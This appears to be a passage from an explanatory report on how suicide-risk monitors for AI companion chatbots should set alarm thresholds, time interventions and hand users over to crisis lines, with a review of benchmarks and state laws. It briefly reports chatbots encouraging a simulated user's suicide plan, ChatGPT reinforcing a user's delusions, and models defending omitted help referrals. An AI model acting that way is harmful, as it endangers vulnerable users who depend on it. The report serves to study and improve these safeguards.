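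Clinicians who label a monitor's alarms also have trouble recognizing crises. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance at detecting psychiatric crises. When two clinicians reviewed the labels on the NVIDIA messages, they changed 55 of the 794. A measured false alarm rate of 1% or 2% may therefore partly reflect mistakes in the labels.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

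A monitor's intervention can be justified even when the alarm is probably false. A smoke detector that usually goes off because of burnt toast is still worth having, because checking the kitchen is easy and a fire is terrible.

To make this more exact, let *p* be the probability that the user is in danger, *B* the benefit of intervening if he is, and *C* the cost of intervening if he is not. On average, intervening produces a benefit of *pB* and a cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth doing when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

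*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The table applies this rule to three responses. The costs and benefits are illustrative, and only the ratio between them affects the result.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm (*C*) | Benefit of a correct one (*B*) | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in: the companion model asks whether the user is thinking about suicide | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Takeover: a person or another model replaces the companion model | 20 | 80 | 20% |
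| Emergency dispatch without consent | 500 | 500 | 50% |

An unnecessary check-in usually causes a moment of awkwardness. A takeover interrupts a conversation that may have been helping, and the user might be more guarded next time. An unnecessary police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and other users who hear about it may stop confiding in the app.

If 12% of alarms are real, as in the first example, an average alarm would justify a check-in but not a takeover or a dispatch. If the company sent the police after every alarm, officers would visit 9,985 people a week who were not in danger.

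*B* is the value of a life multiplied by the extra chance that dispatching police saves it, compared with the best alternative. The threshold for dispatch can therefore be well above zero, even though a life is worth far more than avoiding an unwelcome police visit. Suppose saving a life is worth 10,000 units on this scale. If dispatch would save one more person in 20 than staying in the conversation would, *B* is 500 and the threshold is 50%. If the user has already begun an attempt, dispatch might save one more person in two, which raises *B* to 5,000 and lowers the threshold to about 9%.

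This fits the Lifeline's rule that counselors must send help when a suicide attempt is in progress, although the Lifeline did not derive that rule from a formula.

Nobody seems to have measured *B* or *C* for companion models, and people will disagree about them. It may be easier to ask clinicians and people who have used crisis services how many false alarms they would accept for each correct one. They could answer without assigning a number to a life. A 2% threshold for check-ins means accepting up to 49 unnecessary check-ins for each necessary one. A 20% threshold for takeovers means accepting up to four unnecessary takeovers for each necessary one, and a 50% threshold for dispatches means accepting up to one unnecessary dispatch for each necessary one.

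The rule also requires a probability for the particular user, and the 12% is an average over everyone the monitor flags. The risk is probably well below 12% for a user who writes that he sees no point in anything, and well above it for one who describes what he will do tonight. The monitor's estimates therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 users it rates at 20% risk are in danger.

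One cutoff on one risk score cannot work for all three responses. If a company set the cutoff at 2%, it would send the police to people who were merely sad. If it set the cutoff at 50%, its companion model would not check in with many suicidal users. The responses also depend on different dangers. A check-in is useful if the user is having any suicidal thoughts, whereas sending the police makes sense only if he is likely to act very soon.

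### Who would read all the alarms?

A check-in needs no staff, but a person should decide on anything as serious as a dispatch. Suppose a trained reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm. The app with one million users would need 945 hours of review a week, or about 24 full-time reviewers, which is expensive but possible. The reviewers would spend an average of 42 minutes for each user they found who was really in danger.

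The same monitor on ChatGPT, which has 900 million weekly users, would raise about 10.2 million alarms a week. Reading them all would take more than 21,000 full-time reviewers, even without breaks.

ChatGPT's optional Trusted Contact feature covers far fewer cases, and OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

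Missed alerts are also a problem. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such failures. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*, the public does not know how long alerts take to reach parents or how often the system fails to send them. Without those numbers, parents can't easily judge how much to rely on the feature.

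Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve everything, because people struggle to stay alert for rare events. Scult and colleagues argue that the job gets harder as the AI improves. A reviewer who once made clinical judgments ends up waiting for the AI to make an occasional mistake.

An automated flag helps reviewers find users in danger. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 conversations in a shift, each with a different user. If she picks them at random from the app in the example, she will come across a user in danger about once every three shifts. If she reads only conversations the monitor flags, she will come across about 24 in each shift.

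But the flagged conversations expose her to alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. About 88% of the alarms she reads are false, so she could dismiss them all unread and still be right that often. A company that rates its reviewers on speed and overall accuracy might reward her for doing that. The company would do better to mix in old cases with known answers and measure how many of the dangerous ones she catches.

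Nelson and colleagues recommend human review partly to prevent alarm fatigue. Review would protect a therapist or relative, who would receive only the alarms that pass it, but the reviewer could become fatigued instead. How Grow Therapy chooses conversations for review should help, though Scult and colleagues do not report how often their reviewers miss a danger.

### Could 988 handle the extra people?

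Instead of hiring reviewers, many companies show users a crisis line's number, which passes the work to the line's counselors. KFF reports that 988 received more than 600,000 contacts in every month of the year before July 2026. From late 2025, the monthly total was often close to 700,000 or more, which is around 160,000 a week. In a 2025 survey, 89% of call center leaders said they had some difficulty finding the resources to hire staff.

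ChatGPT has users all over the world and 988 serves only the United States, so we can't compare their totals directly. If we assume, for a sense of scale, that one in ten ChatGPT users is American, the monitor in the example would raise about a million alarms a week among them, more than six times 988's weekly contacts.

Most people who see a helpline number will not use it. If one in 100 of these users contacted 988, it would get about 10,000 more contacts a week, an increase of roughly 6%. If one in ten did, the increase would be more than 60%. 988's totals presumably include some of these contacts, because ChatGPT already refers people to helplines.

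A false alarm can still help someone, since a person who isn't suicidal may be lonely or frightened and benefit from talking to a counselor. But a person in more danger may have to wait while that counselor is busy. A company with hundreds of millions of users should warn crisis lines before it makes its monitor much more sensitive, and there is a good case for it to help pay for the additional counselors.

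### Does it help to check each alarm first?

A company can reduce false alarms by adding a second check, either by a human reviewer or by asking the user directly. Suppose reviewers correctly keep 90% of the true alarms and correctly dismiss 90% of the false ones. Alternatively, suppose that when the companion model asks flagged users whether they are thinking about killing themselves, 70% of those in danger say yes and so do 2% of the others. The results for one million users would be:

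| Method | Alarms left | Correct alarms | Share correct | People in danger who are missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag alone | 11,335 | 1,350 | 12% | 150 |
| Flag, then human review | 2,214 | 1,215 | 55% | 285 |
| Flag, then a direct question | 1,145 | 945 | 83% | 555 |

These rates are assumptions, and apparently no one has measured them for a companion model, but they do show the tradeoff. Both checks make the remaining alarms much more reliable, but they also discard alarms for some people who are in danger.

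The assumption about human reviewers may be too generous. The safe conversations they see are ones the monitor wrongly flagged, so those conversations are likely to be confusing. If reviewers dismissed only 70% of the false alarms, 29% of the remaining alarms would be correct instead of 55%. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a user's risk is a different task, but reviewers could easily disagree about that too.

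Human review also takes time. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour, which may be fast enough for asking a friend to check in but is far too slow for a suicide attempt in progress. OpenAI acknowledges that even after review, a notification may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

At 12%, the first flag justifies asking the user a question or offering him a helpline, so the companion model can do either immediately while a reviewer reads the conversation. A takeover or a dispatch should wait for the reviewer's judgment. Alarms that suggest an attempt in progress should go to the front of the queue, since someone could die while a reviewer reads through false alarms such as jokes about deadlines.

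Asking users directly whether they are thinking about suicide is faster and needs no staff, but people don't always disclose suicidal thoughts, as Kalafat and Gould's follow-up interviews with callers showed. Some users will also worry that answering "yes" will bring the police.

After a "no", the monitor should therefore lower its estimate of the risk but keep watching for danger. In the example, 405 of the 10,190 flagged users who answer no are in danger. That is about 4%, which is more than 25 times the rate among all users and still above the 2% threshold for a check-in. The companion model shouldn't keep repeating the question, because that would annoy the 96% who are not in danger. It can accept the answer, make sure the user knows where to find help and continue the conversation, while the monitor takes the earlier warning into account when it reads the user's next messages.

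## At what point in a conversation should a monitor act?

After every message, a monitor has to decide whether to act or wait for the next one. Waiting usually brings more evidence and therefore fewer false alarms, but a person in danger may not have time to wait. Weighing the harm of a false alarm against the benefit of a correct one gives a threshold for a single decision, but a monitor makes hundreds of decisions in a long conversation.

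### How small errors add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of safe messages, and its errors are independent. A user who is never in danger then has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of at least one false alarm over 100 messages, and about a 63% chance over 1,000.

In practice, a monitor's errors within a conversation are rarely independent. If a novelist writes about a suicidal character for an hour, a monitor that misreads the first message will probably misread the others. The monitor that Areias and colleagues tested had a specificity of 96% for single turns and 85% for whole conversations, which averaged about 14 turns. Even if only seven of those turns were user messages, independent errors would have caused false alarms in about 25% of safe conversations, but the actual rate was 15%. This comparison is rough because the 96% also covers safe turns in conversations that later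 became dangerous.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found similar clustering in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. When a detector found one risk factor in a reply, it found others in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as their overall rates would predict. Detections also tended to recur in the next reply. The study counted both correct and incorrect detections, but the errors probably cluster for the same reasons.

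Clustering doesn't change the average number of false alarms. At a rate of 0.1% per message, there is one for every ten conversations of 100 messages. If false alarms come in runs of five, only about 2% of conversations have any, but a novelist whose messages trigger them sees five banners. The monitor can avoid most of these by taking into account his earlier explanation that he is writing a book.

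Missed dangers also cluster, which is worse. A monitor with an independent 50% chance of catching each of five worrying messages would miss all five only about 3% of the time. But the Ash user who invented a private code for self-harm could have sent 50 messages in it without setting off the monitor.

### Keeping a running score

A monitor that judges each message separately can approve every one while the conversation becomes dangerous. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which is about chatbots in general, calls this "conversational risk accumulation". The remedy is to keep a score for the whole conversation.

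One way to do this is to start with the share of all users who are in danger and update it after each message. The update depends on the message's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such a message is among users in danger than among safe ones. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

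Engineers often use the logarithm of the odds as the score, so that each message adds to it or subtracts from it. The monitor acts when the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose a man is talking to a companion model. The monitor starts with a 0.15% probability that he is suicidal, based on the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The likelihood ratios in this example are invented.

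| What he writes | Likelihood ratio | Probability from this message alone | Running probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has slept badly since a breakup | 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| He asks how to find a new home for his dog | 2 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| He says his friends will be relieved not to have to worry about him | 5 | 0.7% | 4% |
| He asks how to add his sister to his savings account | 3 | 0.4% | 12% |
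| He says he feels calm now that everything is sorted out | 3 | 0.4% | 29% |

None of these messages alone would reach an illustrative 2% threshold for a check-in. Together, they pass it at the third message and pass a 20% threshold for a takeover by the fifth.

But multiplying the ratios assumes that each message is independent evidence. A man who is moving abroad for a job might also rehome his dog, arrange his savings and feel calm afterward. If one explanation covers several messages, the monitor should give the later ones less weight. Similarly, flags on ten consecutive messages are stronger evidence than one flag, but much weaker than ten independent flags.

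A good running score also limits how many safe users ever trigger a false alarm. If the likelihood ratios are accurate and account for earlier messages, the chance that a safe user's odds ever rise by a factor of *K* is at most 1/*K*, however long he talks. Going from a probability of 0.15% to 2% multiplies the odds by about 13.6, so at most about 7% of safe users would ever get an unnecessary check-in. For the 20% threshold, the limit is about 0.6%. Real likelihood ratios will be less accurate, so a company would have to check these rates on real conversations.

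A monitor that acts when a running score crosses a threshold works only if harmless messages lower the score. If it counts only bad signs, anyone who complains about work for long enough will set it off. But 200 cheerful messages about football could push the score so low that a real warning sign no longer raises it past the threshold. A minimum score would fix this, but false alarms would then slowly accumulate again.

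In a very long conversation, repeated flags can be strong evidence of a problem. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. One flag could easily be a mistake, but a score that carried over from day to day would probably have reached a threshold for intervention well before the month was over. Judging whether that threshold was sensible would also require knowing how often the same tools flag long conversations that are harmless.

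### Did the alarm come in time?

Computer scientists have studied the choice between acting and waiting for about a decade, mostly with posts on Reddit. In the competitions described in *t-SS3* (2019), the organizers split each person's posts into ten chunks. After each chunk, the software could either label the person as depressed (or, in another task, as anorexic) or wait for more posts.

The organizers scored the results with early risk detection error, or ERDE, which Losada and Crestani introduced in 2016. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the costs that an early version used:

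- A correct silence costs nothing.
- A false alarm costs about 0.13.
- A missed case costs 1.
- A correct alarm after *k* posts costs 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*k* − *o*)), where *o* is a deadline that the organizers choose.

With a deadline of five posts, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.12 after three posts, 0.5 after five and 0.88 after seven. After ten posts it is 0.99, almost as high as the penalty for missing the case.

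ERDE would need changes before it suited a companion app. An alarm at the tenth message may still save someone's life, so it should count for much more than no alarm. ERDE also measures delay from the person's first post, so if a user talks about football for 40 messages and mentions suicide in the next one, an alarm one message later would count as far too late.

The penalty for a false alarm is also the same whenever it comes. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests that a false alarm based on very little evidence may be more serious than a later one about someone who has shown ambiguous signs. This seems right for companion apps, where a user who gets a crisis message after saying hello could reasonably be annoyed.

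Another way to account for delay is latency-weighted F1, which *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) describes. It combines a standard accuracy score with the typical number of posts the software needed to detect a real case. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) instead measures the average fraction of the conversation that had passed when the alarm came. That average includes only cases in which the software raised an alarm, so a monitor that caught a few obvious cases immediately and missed the rest would look fast. The paper therefore reports accuracy alongside it.

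Measuring a monitor's delay from the first message that called for action would be better, but clinicians don't always agree which message that was. When more than one of the psychologists in Areias and colleagues' study thought a conversation was dangerous, they chose the same turn as the first sign of risk 61% of the time and were more than one turn apart 25% of the time. The monitor flagged 55% of the dangerous conversations at the turn where the psychologists first saw risk. It was one turn late in 14% and at least two turns late in 21%, and it missed about 8%.

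Some of that lateness comes from the comparison, because the monitor was compared with the quickest psychologist on the panel. But the monitor was early in only 2% of cases, so it does seem to lean toward waiting too long.

### Does risk build up over a conversation?

A running score is most useful if conversations deteriorate gradually. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested this with a system called SIM-VAIL. One AI model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as winning approval for a risky plan. It talks to a chatbot for up to ten turns, and another model scores each reply on 13 kinds of mental health risk. The researchers ran every combination three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

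The AI's replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. With depressed users, the rise was more gradual. The conversations followed four patterns: some stayed safe, some worsened steadily, some went wrong almost immediately and stayed that way, and some went wrong and then recovered. A monitor that waits for a gradual rise would act too late in conversations that go wrong at the start.

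These results come from simulated users instructed to provoke a harmful reply, so part of the rise may come from their persistence. The rise also wasn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concerning behavior) to 10 (clearly harmful behavior). The automated scores are fairly rough, although they agreed with individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other.

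The most useful experiment on when to intervene started from the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7. The researchers continued each conversation twice, once with that reply and once with a safer version. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version, and a difference remained over five further exchanges. This is good evidence for correcting a companion model at its first seriously bad reply, before that reply can influence later ones.

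Liao and colleagues divide the user's condition into five stages: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. They tested only suicidal thoughts and planning, in separate conversations, so the study can't show how a user moves from one stage to the next. Some products did worse when the danger was greater. The three Character.AI characters fully recognized the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about planning. Replika averaged 6 harmful behaviors per conversation about suicidal thoughts and 18 per conversation about planning.

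By contrast, harmful behaviors by the general chatbot GPT-5.5 fell from 3.0 to 1.3. The AI judge may have been stricter when the user was more explicit, but this wouldn't easily explain why GPT-5.5 improved. A company therefore can't assume its companion model will become more careful as the user's statements become more alarming.

### Do safeguards still weaken in long chats?

OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in August 2025 and has since reported several improvements. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update that reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In November, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published an assessment of several leading chatbots that called on companies to fix the same weakness. Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* (2025) quotes the assessment's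 finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in its own tests, which used deliberately difficult cases. When the warning signs were spread across separate conversations, the improvement was 39%. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

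Liao and colleagues provide some outside support, finding that GPT-5.5 recognized the risk in 98% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and in all conversations about suicide planning. Those conversations had only 20 turns, though, while Brooks's lasted for weeks. The problem has probably become smaller, but there is little public evidence about very long conversations, so a monitor should keep checking as closely even after the companion model has handled the first hundred messages well.

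### Should a companion model ask early?

The 988 Lifeline requires counselors to ask every caller about suicide within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages. This limits how long an attempt in progress can go unnoticed.

Asking everyone about suicide would produce far more unnecessary questions on a companion app than on a crisis line. If 40% of a crisis line's callers are suicidal, a counselor asks 1.5 people unnecessarily for each person who needed the question. If 0.15% of an app's users are in danger, the companion model would ask about 666. If it asked only users whose risk was at least 2%, it would ask at most 49. People who got the question every time they opened the app would also soon learn to dismiss it without thinking.

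A companion model should therefore ask about suicide or self-harm promptly after the first sign of distress. In tests by Liao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked directly in their first reply when a simulated 13-year-old began by writing that everyone would be better off without her. In a matching conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still suggesting distractions at the eleventh turn, after she had said that she wanted to disappear.

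If more than one in 50 of an app's users are in danger, then by the same 2% rule the app should routinely ask everyone. That could well be true of an app for people with severe depression.

Asking also tends to be more informative than waiting. In the invented conversation, the man's risk is about 4% after his third message. Suppose again that 70% of people in danger would answer yes to a direct question, along with 2% of everyone else. A yes would raise the probability that he is in danger to about 61%, and a no would lower it to about 1.4%. Waiting for two more messages instead would raise the probability to only 29%, and he might stop writing before then.

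If he answers "yes", the companion model should ask whether he has done anything to harm himself today and whether he is safe now. The monitor can use his answers to decide how urgently he needs a person.

If he says no, his next two messages would still bring the probability back up to about 11%. The companion model could then ask what he has sorted out. This is more natural than repeating the first question, and it lets him mention the job abroad. If he jokes or changes the subject, the monitor shouldn't count that as a no.

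The companion model also has to respond well when a user answers honestly about suicidal thoughts. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b invited users who showed signs of suicide risk to keep talking in only 14% of its replies. After seven turns, it was 16% as likely to do so as on the first turn. A user who admits to suicidal thoughts and finds the conversation closing down may not admit to them again, so the monitor should check the model's replies after the question especially carefully.

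### When waiting is wrong

A single message can be enough for a monitor to act. If a user writes that he has already begun an attempt, the likelihood ratio might be 2,000, which would raise the monitor's estimate from 0.15% to 75%. A running score can reflect that jump as long as it doesn't limit how much one message counts, but a rule that requires several flags would not act on that message alone.

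ChatGPT's alerts to parents may have this kind of problem. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the institute's wider tests, four alerts arrived, all for accounts with a longer history of such conversations. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and another came three days after. The other two came after an August 2026 update, within an hour of testing on those topics.

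The institute concluded that the alerts seem to depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. That could explain the results for some of the test accounts, but others had been linked for longer. Whatever the cause, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could be in danger the first time she mentions suicide.

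Waiting is also a mistake when there may not be another message. If the man with the dog thanks the companion model and says goodbye, the model should ask its question before he leaves. The monitor could lower the threshold when a user says goodbye, as long as the user has already shown some sign of distress. Without that condition, the companion model would ask about suicide whenever someone said goodnight.

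The companion model's behavior can also make delay dangerous. In one of Liao and colleagues' conversations, a simulated user described an explicit plan to a Character.AI character, which encouraged the user. A content filter interrupted only at the 18th turn, and at the 19th the character went back to discussing the plan.

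## What does a good transfer to a person require?

When a monitor flags that a user needs a person, someone still has to connect the user to one. Crisis lines have the same problem when they ask a 911 center for an ambulance. NENA (2025), an association for people who run 911 services, worked with crisis line staff on a standard for these handoffs. The standard is voluntary and leaves a lot to local agreements, but every 988 center must have a formal agreement with at least its nearest 911 center.

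### From 988 to 911, step by step

Suppose a woman on the phone with a 988 counselor has begun a suicide attempt. The counselor normally doesn't transfer her anywhere. He keeps talking with her while a supervisor calls 911, so she never has to wait on hold. The supervisor should give the dispatcher:

- her location, or any part of it that she has mentioned
- her name and phone number
- the specific reasons for concern, such as a plan, a time or something she has already done
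- whether she agrees to the contact with 911
- anything that could affect the responders' safety or help them respond
- the center's callback number, the counselor's name or ID, and a reference number if there is one

The callback number lets the dispatcher ask a question without ringing the woman's phone in the middle of her conversation. The reference number helps both centers find the right record when the crisis center later needs to know whether responders reached her. Responders also need to know whether she consented, since someone who has refused help may not open the door.

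The counselor can transfer the call itself if she is willing and able to tell 911 where she is. In NENA's standard and sample documents, a warm transfer works roughly like this:

1. The counselor explains the transfer and asks her to agree to it.
2. He calls the 911 center that covers her location while she stays on the line.
3. He briefs the dispatcher so that she doesn't have to repeat herself.
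4. She gives her location and answers the dispatcher's questions.
5. He can stay on the line. If he plans to leave, he tells the dispatcher first.

The 911 center may be busy, or the call may drop during the transfer. NENA tells centers to have a procedure for each of these problems but leaves the details to them. In one of its training scenarios, under the heading "Who calls back?", a caller's breathing and alertness get worse, and the caller hangs up without giving a location. The standard doesn't specify who should call back. The two centers should agree on this before a transfer starts, because if both call at once, each may get a busy signal.

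When the standard was published, 988 and 911 could not transfer text conversations to each other. The crisis center must instead pass the information to 911, which must confirm receipt, and NENA strongly recommends that the counselor keep texting with the person in the meantime. This is probably the closer precedent for a companion app, where most conversations are in text. The companion model would keep talking with the user while someone else contacted the next helper.

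### Why 911 and 988 know different things

Part of the difference comes from what callers expect. People who call 988 are promised confidentiality, and the service tries to get their informed consent. People who call 911 generally expect to give the dispatcher their details. NENA requires dispatchers to explain what 988 is and get the caller's consent before transferring them there. The dispatcher should also give the counselor an incident number and say whether responders are on their way.

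A 988 counselor normally receives only the caller's phone number, whereas an emergency call to 911 comes with location information. A 988 supervisor who calls a distant 911 center usually has to use its administrative line, where the dispatcher sees no location. The directories of these lines are incomplete and contain errors. The supervisor therefore has to find the right center and tell the dispatcher where the caller is.

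A cold referral is occasionally better. If a 988 caller has an unrelated medical emergency, NENA allows the counselor to tell her to hang up and dial 911, if that is safe, because a direct call gives the dispatcher her location quickly. The same could apply to a user who needs an ambulance and can phone for one. Telling him to call 911 may get help to him sooner than finding a counselor and writing a careful briefing.

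A company that runs a companion app may know even less than 988 does about where a user is. It might have only an email address and a rough location from his internet connection, which wouldn't be enough to send an ambulance to him. The companion model should therefore ask where he is while he is still willing to answer, and explain why it is asking.

### Do warm transfers work?

NENA calls warm transfers a recognized best practice and strongly recommends against cold ones, but it provides no data on outcomes. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, also lists warm handoffs among the approaches people use to prevent suicide. These recommendations reflect professional judgment and don't show how much difference a warm transfer makes.

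The numbers that NENA asks 911 centers to collect would only partly help, including how many callers they divert to 988, how many of those callers return to 911, and how long transfers take. A high return rate could be a sign that dispatchers are sending the wrong people to 988. But none of these numbers would show how many callers hang up while they wait, whether the second helper received a useful briefing, or whether the callers were safe the next day.

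There is better evidence that cold referrals often fail. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only a minority of people called a crisis line after seeing its number during an online search about suicide. Many people also miss their follow-up appointments after emergency care for a suicidal crisis.

A warm transfer may not fix this, because someone who wouldn't call a number might also hang up on a counselor. Nepal and colleagues also cite research on programs that encourage people to seek help. The programs improved people's attitudes but, on average, did not change whether they sought help. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to accept help.

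Comparing ordinary warm and cold transfers would not settle the question, because counselors choose which callers to transfer and how. A caller who agrees to wait for a dispatcher may already be more willing to accept help than one who only takes a phone number.

In a fairer test, a company could show a crisis line's number to every user who agrees to talk with a counselor, then randomly choose half of them to have the companion model stay with them until the counselor answers. The main result would be how many users in each group talked with a counselor. The test would not show whether fewer people died.

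A companion model can also wait with thousands of users at once during warm transfers, whereas a counselor who waits on the line with one caller can't answer another. The crisis line still needs enough counselors to answer all those users.

### What chatbots do instead

Chatbots mostly make cold referrals, and the quality varies. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages, and clinicians edited a checklist for each conversation. Three AI models then judged whether each chatbot's final reply satisfied each item.

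Chatbots missed at least one of the clinicians' recommended steps for getting help in 35.3% of the crises they fully recognized. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

The 35.3% is the share of conversations with a missing step, not the share with no referral. Rein and colleagues looked more closely at 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 5.5% offered no route to human help at all, while 18% offered none in the final reply. If those 200 are typical, and the replies with no missing step all included a referral, chatbots offered no route to a person in about 2% of the crises they recognized.

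More often, the referral was generic or incomplete. For example, a chatbot might tell a teenager to "reach out to a professional" when she needs a service she can text without her parents hearing. Some of the failures are also debatable, because a user who has just seen a helpline number may not need to see it again. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had offered help earlier but not in its last reply, the only one the benchmark scores.

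Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies beside replies that included the missing item. In 39.4% of cases involving practical help, the model's output explicitly defended the omission. The researchers don't try to settle whether the models or the clinicians had better judgment.

A private prompt may not be enough to fix an incomplete referral. When the researchers gave a model its own account of what a reply had lacked, it then met the missing requirement only 53.2% of the time. This is another reason for a monitor to check the next reply.

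The conversations were simulated, most of the longer ones had only three user messages, and longer replies tended to score better. A more basic limitation is that the benchmark grades what chatbots write, so a chatbot could get a perfect score for a cold referral even if a real user would never have made the call.

### When the user says no

A good referral has to work even if the person refuses it at first. Nepal and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations and 17 chatbots. Each simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. One refusal was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

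Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, doing so in the first reply of 99.7% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

A chatbot that stops repeating a referral sooner isn't necessarily less safe. A counselor who repeated a phone number ten times would not be doing a good job. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while he was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but after the change of subject it asked about his safety in only 0.7% of its replies.

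More worryingly, chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This could make the user feel less alone in the moment, but it may also make them see less need to talk to a person.

Almost none of the chatbots tried to find out why the user was refusing. Of 8,818 replies that urged him to get help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping him. The answer could determine which kind of transfer might work:

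- If he is afraid that the crisis line will send the police, the companion model can explain that this is rare, and be honest about when it happens.
- If he can't talk without someone overhearing, it can offer a text or chat service.
- If he dreads telling the whole story again, it can offer to write a summary for the counselor.
- If he had a bad experience with one helpline, it can suggest another service or a person he trusts.

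The study didn't test whether these responses persuade real people to accept help. Its simulated users repeated the same scripted refusals without explaining them. The researchers connected to the models directly, without the safety features a consumer app might add, so the study doesn't show how often users of the Claude app, for example, would see its crisis banner. A monitor could leave a banner on the screen while the companion model asks what is keeping the user from accepting help. The user would still have the number, so the conversation wouldn't have to keep returning to it.

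### Is a phone number enough for the law?

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot companies to show users who express suicidal thoughts a notification that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The current text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, also bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Companies must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

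New York's law is similar. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, along with a notification that refers the user to a service such as 988.

On a plain reading, a company meets the referral requirement in both New York and California if it displays a crisis line number when the user expresses suicidal thoughts. A number permanently displayed at the bottom of the screen probably isn't enough, because both laws connect the notification to what the user has said. New York also requires the company to detect suicidal thoughts, and California requires it to prevent harmful content. But neither law's referral rule requires anyone to check whether the user got through, stay with him or brief the counselor.

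Under the California Legislature's 2025 act, companies must begin reporting in July 2027 how many of these referral notifications they issued. The counts could reveal a chatbot that almost never refers anyone, but they won't show how many people reached a counselor. A company with a very sensitive monitor could also report a high count made up mostly of false alarms.

It is less clear which general chatbots the laws cover. In *AB 1988* (2026), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treats ChatGPT and Gemini as potential companion chatbots. New York's definitions, published by the New York State Senate, exclude systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company might argue that its general chatbot is excluded, even though people use it for comfort.

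California will require more for children under SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 10, 2026. Its crisis rules take effect on July 1, 2027. If a company determines that a child is at "credible and imminent" risk of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could seriously endanger the child, or it can give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline.

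The second option is closer to a transfer than displaying a number is, but a button that dials 988 would probably satisfy it. The law doesn't require the chatbot to wait with the child or send the counselor any information. The law also limits children to one hour per session unless a parent changes the setting, so companies should make sure the limit doesn't end a chat while a child is waiting for a counselor.

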